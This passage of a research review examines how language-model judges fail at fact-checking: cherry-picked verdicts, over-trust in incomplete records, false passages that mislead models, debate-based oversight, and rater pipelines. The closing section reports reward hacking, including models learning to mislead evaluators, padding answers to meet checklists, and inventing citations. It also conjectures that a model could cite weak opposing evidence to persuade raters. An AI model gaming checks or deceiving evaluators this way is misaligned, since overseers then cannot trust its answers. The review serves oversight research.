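*Cherry-pick Override* tested whether judges give one-sided verdicts because they don't recognize that the evidence conflicts. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then used its list to decide. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a side on claims where the evidence conflicted, they had listed evidence for the other side in about two thirds of cases, with a median of two opposing items.

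A separate test produced similar figures. In a new conversation, these two models were asked whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation for claims on which they had originally chosen a side. They answered yes, with quotations for each side, in 66% and 62% of cases, but did so for only 8% and 12% of the one-sided claims that they had judged correctly. The other two models failed the study's checks on this method, so the test can't show whether they recognize conflicts they don't report. Because the question directs attention to the conflict, the results also don't prove that either of the first two models was using that information when it gave its original verdict.

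A person who skips the null trials of compound K needs a better display. But if a language model lists all six trials and still answers "supports", a different countermeasure is needed, because better retrieval won't help when the model already has the evidence.

Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but part of the gain was not a real improvement. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims, but it also gave 11 more false "conflicting" verdicts on the 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way. Mostly, it just answered "conflicting" more often, whatever the evidence. The improvement in gpt-oss-120b was more genuine, with 14 fewer one-sided verdicts and no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts.

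The study tested other fixes on the panel of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini), and they had a similar drawback.

| Rule for the panel | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no "conflicting" option | 89% | 95% |
| Majority vote with the option | 19% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10% | 67% |
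| No one-sided verdict below 0.90 confidence | 11% | 65% |
| Separate check for mixed evidence | 10% | 65% |
| That check plus a 0.85 confidence threshold | 9% | 64% |

Providing the option made by far the biggest difference. Each later fix removed around half of the remaining one-sided verdicts, but lost 11 to 14 correct verdicts per 100 one-sided claims. Average confidence was similar for one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims (0.90) and correct verdicts on one-sided claims (0.93), so it was of little use for separating them. Majority voting also discarded useful warnings. In 13 of the 27 one-sided verdicts with complete votes, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to choose a side.

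The judges also sometimes chose a side when they should have answered "not enough information". The panel did so on 17% of the claims with insufficient evidence, close to its 19% rate on claims with conflicting evidence. More searching might supply the missing evidence in the insufficient cases, but the judge already has what it needs in the conflicting ones.

### When a record leaves something out

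Source scores and retraction lists give a judge a short fact about a document. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) show how such facts can stop a model from using the document itself. They studied RFCs, technical standards for the internet whose publisher records which document replaced which. An answer can quote an old RFC perfectly and still be wrong because a newer one had replaced it by the date in question.

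For each of 48 replacements, the judge received an answer citing the old document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. In some conditions, the judge also received a line from a record giving the document's status.

With a correct record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The record also reduced false alarms on 48 answers that cited a document a newer one had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, each judge wrongly called 6 to 9 of these documents replaced. With the record, three judges made no such errors and Claude Opus 4.5 made four.

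Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught, with false alarms out of 48 in brackets.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 23 (8) |
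| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 5 (1) |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges missed 77 outdated citations and raised no objection to 75 of them, so someone reading the replies would have had no sign of a problem. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped.

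Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not restore performance. Gemini caught 6, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. The new wording accurately described a gap in the record, but it was still enough to make the judges miss what the texts showed.

The warning worked much better for three of the judges, although Claude's recovery was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But false alarms returned along with correct detections. The record was correct about every document in the false-alarm test, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts case by case would have had no reason to raise more false alarms. The judges seem to have started relying on the texts instead of the record.

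A judge can reasonably rely on an official-looking record when nothing suggests that it has gaps. Some false alarms were also defensible, since a few of the updates introduced a new version of a protocol that a reader might prefer. The test covers only one collection and uses abstracts instead of full documents. Even so, it suggests that a line such as "no retraction recorded" could make a judge less critical of a paper like Wakefield's before it was retracted.

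In an early trial of the experiment, another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, rejected nearly every old document, even when it was still current. It caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of 48 citations of the same documents at dates before they were replaced.

### Which evidence changes a model's answer

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models of that time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. The seller's page about compound K would have done well by that standard, because it is almost entirely about the compound.

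Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Molfetta and colleagues that suggests authority can also mislead models. The models trusted authoritative but false legal sources too much, and larger models seemed more susceptible.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a passage with one false statement makes a model abandon a correct answer. They tested fifteen systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without any documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer. In one example, a model that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" switched to "Uncharted". Under "strict" instructions, the model had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even when they seemed mistaken, while "soft" instructions let it prefer its own knowledge.

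On one set of trivia questions, the seven large commercial systems adopted the false answer 22% of the time under strict instructions to follow the documents and 10% under soft ones. For four smaller open models, the rates were 37% and 25%. Four models trained specifically to search did worst, at 48% and 38%. Strict instructions therefore raised the rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points in each group. In a separate check of two small models, strict instructions made them drop more correct answers without clearly helping them correct wrong ones.

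These models were answering questions, and a judge's task can be different. A judge deciding whether a passage supports a claim should follow the passage even when it is false, but the same instruction makes a judge easier to fool when it is deciding whether the claim is true. A developer should ask for the two verdicts separately and tell the judge to follow the passage strictly only for the verdict on support.

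The position of the false statement also mattered. In a smaller test of two models under strict instructions, a false answer near the end of the passage misled them about 10 percentage points more often than one in the middle. Under soft instructions, position made no clear difference. Someone writing a page to influence model judges could exploit this by putting false claims near the end.

### Debate and separate roles for models

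Human judges in earlier experiments often did better with a debate than with a single adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with model judges on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The judges did better with debate on every set, but the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, as in the human studies.

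Comparing debate with unaided judges is more informative. Debate improved accuracy when the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. On questions without a hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, and found that judges were as easily convinced by its wrong choices as by its correct ones. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices in debates.

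These models are old, but later results give little reason to expect more from debate when the judge can read the evidence. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured procedure on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving every method the same evidence mixed with passages about other claims.

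In this procedure, an advocate proposes quotations for or against the claim, and a challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks each quotation word for word. An auditor then reads the quotations without knowing which side they were meant to help, and the program accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets it the same way as the model that proposed it. The program bases its verdict on the accepted findings, and gives no verdict if there are none. This is close to the adversary that Menick and colleagues proposed, with safeguards against invented quotations and a biased auditor.

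| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Correct on the 45 conflicting claims | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 186 | 7 | 3,754 |
| Five readings by that judge, majority vote | 196 | 6 | 18,678 |
| Separate roles, same model | 164 | 0 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled when the roles reach a verdict | 195 | 7 or fewer | about 21,000 |
| One larger judge (Qwen 3.5 27B) | 156 | 1 | 3,824 |

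The roles were no better than asking the same model five times with the passages in a different order. They also failed on the claims that matter most for cherry-picking. The program could return "conflicting" only if there were accepted findings on both sides, which happened in only two of 958 verdicts across six versions of the procedure. In the compound K case, the challenger could quote a null trial, but the auditor could still reject either that trial or the favourable one, leaving a one-sided result.

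About half of the claims ended without a verdict, usually because the auditor classified the quotations as neither supporting nor refuting the claim. The larger judge lost points for similar reasons. It did not confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. This judgment is arguably stricter rather than worse, and instructions written for the larger model might have changed the result.

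Changing the auditor's size altered whether the verdict was correct for 19–20% of claims. Changing the proposers of the quotations altered it for 8–10%, about the same as changing the order of the passages. Using an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent. Google's Gemma 4 31B and the larger Qwen model, each working as a single judge, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

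Pavlíček and colleagues also ran a test with all the relevant evidence removed, leaving only passages written for other claims. The single judge still gave a one-sided or conflicting verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the separate roles did so on 38. Most of these verdicts matched the dataset's label, so the models may have relied on memory or found something useful in the other passages. But for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, the program confirmed the quotation, and the auditor agreed that it refuted the claim. Evidence about the wrong subject can therefore pass both a word-for-word check and an independent reading.

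### Which remedies carry over to models

A model judge needs a search for counter-evidence as much as a person does, but it also needs a verdict for mixed evidence and a clear definition of when to use it. A program could then compare the judge's verdict with its list of evidence, and send the claim to a person if the list has items on both sides but the verdict picks one. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims after listing the evidence, and this check would have caught 18 of them. Nobody has measured how many good verdicts the check would flag, and even a trivial objection on the list would trigger it.

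Showing more context should be easier with models, since a developer can include the whole trial report without tiring the reader. A coverage requirement should also be easier to apply, because twelve passages are not much for a model to read. However, none of these experiments varied how much of the text around a misleading quotation the judge saw. It is unknown whether a model would give enough weight to the sentence about dropouts, and the results on conflicting evidence are a reason to test this.

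Source labels influence model judges, perhaps too strongly. Knight Foundation found no implied truth effect in people, but model judges did treat the absence of a recorded problem as reassurance. A safer design would have the judge assess the texts before it sees any score or record, and have a program look up the record separately. The developer could then see when the two disagree. In the RFC test, accepting an objection from either check would have caught 47 of 48 outdated citations with GPT-5.5, but it would also have let through the eight false alarms the model raised from the texts alone.

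Debate carries over least well from human raters to models. It helps a judge who can't see the source, which is common for human raters but rare for models. Majority voting carries over only partly. It helped a lot when the voters were people, but five readings by one model gained only about three points over a single reading. Adding models from other companies may not help much either if they make the same mistakes.

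## Combining the methods within a limited rater budget

Software can look for missing context and opposing evidence on every answer, but people can judge only some answers, for a few minutes each. A developer has to decide which checks to run and what the rater should see at the end. The developer also has to decide the order of the checks, because some remedies undo others.

### How the remedies interfere

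Source filters can remove what a counter-evidence search finds. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for each claim and keeps only results from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates well. It also drops outlets that the site places clearly on the left or right, however accurate their reporting. The filter kept only 9.6% of links for claims that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles and 15.8% for claims that combine three, but more than 86% on two other datasets.

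Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that searches on complex claims return many unreliable sources. Some of the deleted links may instead have led to unrated sites. The system was about as accurate on the two-article claims as the best comparison system, so the deletions did no obvious harm there. But a filter this severe can leave one-sided evidence even if it favours neither side. If each of the six null trials of compound K independently had a 9.6% chance of passing the filter, all six would be removed 55% of the time.

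Coverage requirements take up raters' limited reading time. Si and colleagues showed people ten passages per claim, averaging 188 words each, or almost 1,900 words in total. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, these would take nearly eight minutes to read. People spent 2.53 minutes per claim, including the decision, so they must have skimmed. Raters would probably also skim twelve full passages about compound K.

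Wider context can make a separate search unnecessary. If the answer quotes a systematic review, the rest of that document may list all ten trials. Even in the report of a single trial, the sentence about dropouts is enough to show that the quotation doesn't support the claim.

### An order of steps

These interactions suggest running the cheap, decisive checks first and leaving anything that discards evidence until late.

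1. Run the exact checks: the verbatim check, then a lookup of retractions. They cost almost nothing, and a rater shouldn't spend time on an invented quotation.
2. Have a model read the rest of the quoted document for anything that changes the verdict. This step has to come before any counting, because the quoted trial of compound K looks favourable until someone reads the next sentence.
3. Search for counter-evidence without a source filter. Skip this step if the project only asks whether the quotation supports the answer, or if step 2 has already settled the question.
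4. Merge duplicates and attach source labels. By now the developer can see how many supporting and opposing passages a filter would have removed.
5. Choose about five passages for the rater, from both sides, and summarize the rest as counts. The coverage requirement applies to what the software collects, not to what the screen shows.
6. Ask for the rater's verdict before showing any verdict from an AI.

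The experiments covered so far tested these steps separately, so the order is an inference from their results. If the model in step 2 misses the correction, every later step treats the quoted trial as favourable.

For compound K, the quotation passes the verbatim check and the trial has no retraction. A model reads the trial report and finds the sentence about dropouts. If the rater only has to judge support, they see the two sentences together, mark the answer unsupported and move on.

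If the project's question is whether the compound works, the software keeps searching. Suppose its search returns the other three favourable trials, three of the six null ones and both of the seller's pages. It merges the two pages and labels them "sells this product". One of the null trials is a preprint on an unfamiliar site. A filter would have deleted it, but the software keeps it and labels it "not peer-reviewed".

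The rater sees the quoted trial with its correction, two null trials and two favourable ones. Underneath, the rater reads that three trials found a benefit, three found none, one lost its benefit once the researchers counted the dropouts, and the search may have missed others. The search found only half of the null trials, but the rater still has enough evidence to reject the unqualified claim that compound K shortens colds.

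### When passages are worth the time

Step 6 assumes that raters should read evidence rather than an AI's explanation. This costs time, and the results from Si and colleagues give a rough idea of when it pays. Let *q* be the share of explanations that reach the wrong verdict. People's average accuracy with each display is then:

explanation: 0.87(1 − *q*) + 0.35*q* = 0.87 − 0.52*q*

passages: 0.79(1 − *q*) + 0.54*q* = 0.79 − 0.25*q*

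Passages and explanations give equal accuracy when 0.27*q* = 0.08, or *q* ≈ 0.30. Passages give higher accuracy if more than about 30% of the explanations are wrong. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, so explanations give slightly higher accuracy, at 75.6% compared with 73.5% for passages.

Raters also took only 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations. In an hour, a rater could judge about 59 claims with explanations and get 45 right, or judge 24 with passages and get 17 right. But correct verdicts per hour is a poor measure, because a rater who tossed a coin for every claim would get more right than one using either method.

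It would be fairer to compare the methods after using the saved time to collect extra votes. Together, three people with explanations take about three minutes, not much more than one person with passages. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right 95% of the time when the explanation was right, but only 28% of the time when it was wrong. Average accuracy at *q* = 0.22 would rise to 81%, but the group would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than one person reading the same explanation.

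The 30% break-even point is very uncertain. Each group of 16 people made only about 70 judgments on claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Judging by the spread between participants, the eight-point advantage of explanations on the other claims could plausibly be from −2 to 18 points. The break-even point would be close to 50% if the advantage were 18 points, but if it were zero, passages would be better whenever any explanations were wrong.

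The formula also assumes that the four accuracies stay the same as *q* changes, which they probably wouldn't. The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were harder even for people who had no help. A better model would get a different and probably harder set of claims wrong. Its wrong explanations might also be harder to recognize. When people overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself, and newer models are likely to contradict themselves less often.

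Poor retrieval further complicates the choice between passages and explanations. GPT-3.5 was wrong on about 20% of the claims for which the search had found all the necessary evidence, and on 32% of the others. By the 30% rule, the second group should get passages instead of explanations. But people's accuracy with passages also fell sharply when evidence was missing, so improving the search is more important for these claims than changing the display.

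### When missed errors cost more

Average accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors, where the rater accepts a wrong answer, and false alarms, where the rater rejects a right one. In training, a missed error often does more harm because it rewards a falsehood, while a false alarm only wastes a good example.

Suppose a missed error costs *C* times as much as a false alarm, and that the AI's explanation always defends the answer under review. The average cost per answer, with a false alarm counting as 1, is:

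explanation: 0.65*qC* + 0.13(1 − *q*)

passages: 0.46*qC* + 0.21(1 − *q*)

Passages cost less when *q* is above 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.19*C*).

| Cost of a missed error, relative to a false alarm | Passages are better when the share of wrong explanations is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |

At GPT-3.5's error rate and a fivefold cost, passages cost 0.67 per answer and a single explanation 0.82. The three votes have the highest average accuracy but become the most expensive method, at 0.83. The assumption about explanations matters here because GPT-3.5 sometimes called a true claim false, and raters who followed it then raised a false alarm instead of missing an error. Si and colleagues' split doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors.

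The same calculation can include rater time. Passages take 1.52 minutes longer per answer than the explanation. If a false alarm does as much harm as losing 20 minutes of rater time, and a miss does five times that harm, then at *q* = 0.22 passages prevent harm worth about 2.9 minutes per answer, so they are worth using. If a miss does only twice the harm of a false alarm, passages prevent only 0.4 minutes' worth, and the explanation is the better choice.

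A developer can also choose what to display for each item. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences where it had low confidence, well above the 30% threshold, and on about 8% of the rest. If accepting a wrong AI judgment and rejecting a correct one are given equal weight, only the low-confidence sentences would justify reading passages. If accepting a wrong judgment is given five times the weight, the other sentences would be right at the break-even point.

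### A threshold in practice

The same trade-off arises when software decides which claims have enough support to need no further attention. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a research paper's claims against other literature, the paper's own derivations and experimental design, and sometimes its code. A language model judges whether each check found sufficient support, and a program then labels the claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

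A setting called the gate determines how many of the applicable checks must succeed before the program can label a claim supported. The lenient gate requires one, the default requires two thirds (rounded up), and the strict gate requires all. With three applicable checks, that means one, two or three.

| Gate | Flawed or questioned claims labelled supported | Sound claims labelled supported |
|---|---|---|
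| Default | 6.8% (207 of 3,050) | 77.6% (3,130 of 4,033) |
| Lenient | 10.4% (about 317) | 84.7% (about 3,416) |

Yue and colleagues call the first rate false support and the second coverage. Switching to the lenient gate clears about 286 more sound claims and about 110 more bad ones, or 2.6 sound claims for each bad one. The lenient gate is therefore worthwhile only if wrongly clearing a bad claim is less than 2.6 times as bad as leaving a sound one for a person to check.

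That ratio depends on how common bad claims are, and they made up 43% of this set. If they made up 10%, the lenient gate would clear about 18 sound claims for each extra bad one and would be much easier to justify. A developer has to estimate this share again before using a threshold from one project in another.

Under every gate, an unresolved contradiction blocks the "supported" label. For compound K, the null trials would therefore block the label if the system found them. The gate matters most when a search finds no contradictions. Searches miss many contradictions, so a developer should not count an empty search as sufficient support.

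It also seems better to let a program apply the final rule. When Yue and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence, assessments and complete rules, it labelled 12.4% of the bad claims and 80.9% of the sound ones as supported. The program with the lenient gate did better on both.

In a small study, ten student reviewers found 9.4 known issues per paper in 24.8 minutes with a FactReview report, compared with 5.6 issues in 95.6 minutes without one. The list of known issues probably favours FactReview, because annotators built it partly from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted. The comparison covered only issues found and minutes spent, so it can't show how often a wrong verdict in a report misled a reviewer.

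### Training a model against the checks

So far the checks only measure answers. If a developer also uses them as a training reward, the model will learn whatever behaviour passes them, which may not be what the developer wanted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so.

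The closest evidence on checklists comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a reward based on how many checklist items a model judge marked as satisfied. Three stronger judges then checked those marks. The share of newly earned medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

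The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of an item. For example, an answer that mentions only one null trial could wrongly get full credit for the item "cites the null trials and says how many there are". Splitting it into two items would help.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. On medical questions with the strong training judge, evaluators who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time, while evaluators without it preferred the original model's 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, and little penalized errors. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the checklist to test whether this weighting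 was the cause, and they trained each model only once. But a coverage requirement also rewards including things, so it could have the same effect.

Padding is the easiest way to exploit such a requirement. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in post-trained models but not in base models. An evaluator that looked only at surface features of citations preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. The study didn't vary the reward during training, so it can't show that the reward caused the inventions, and the models may have been following instructions. A verbatim check would catch most invented sources but not real sources that add nothing.

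*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a reward that discourages irrelevant padding. A model judge checks whether the cited text supports each claim and contains key information about it. Factual claims without citations lose credit. But like ALCE's citation scores, this reward can't detect evidence that an answer leaves out.

A model might also learn to cite only weak opposing evidence, which is conjecture but more worrying. If an answer earns credit for citing any opposing passage, the model could quote the smallest null trial of compound K and dismiss it in the next sentence. The rater would see both sides and become more convinced of the answer. To make this harder, the developer could have a separate adversary choose the opposing evidence, and reward the answer for dealing with the strongest item.

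Rewarding high source scores could similarly teach a model to cite prestigious sites whether or not they have the best evidence. That is also conjecture, but *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in research agents, which came to rely on a few search tools during training and made searches whose results had no effect on their reasoning. The paper's remedy includes altering the retrieved evidence during training and rewarding the agent when its judgment of that evidence changes to match. To test whether a model's answer about compound K depends on the trials it cites, a developer could replace the null trials with favourable ones and see whether the answer changes.

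A developer may not need to reward citations throughout training. Switching off the citation reward for the second half of training the research agent *DR Tulu* (2025) barely changed its average score on four benchmarks (61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it). Those benchmarks don't specifically test for cherry-picking, so the result is only weak evidence about misleading quotations. But it suggests that a developer could leave some checks out of the reward, so the model has no direct incentive to game them, and use them only to measure whether its evidence is getting more one-sided.
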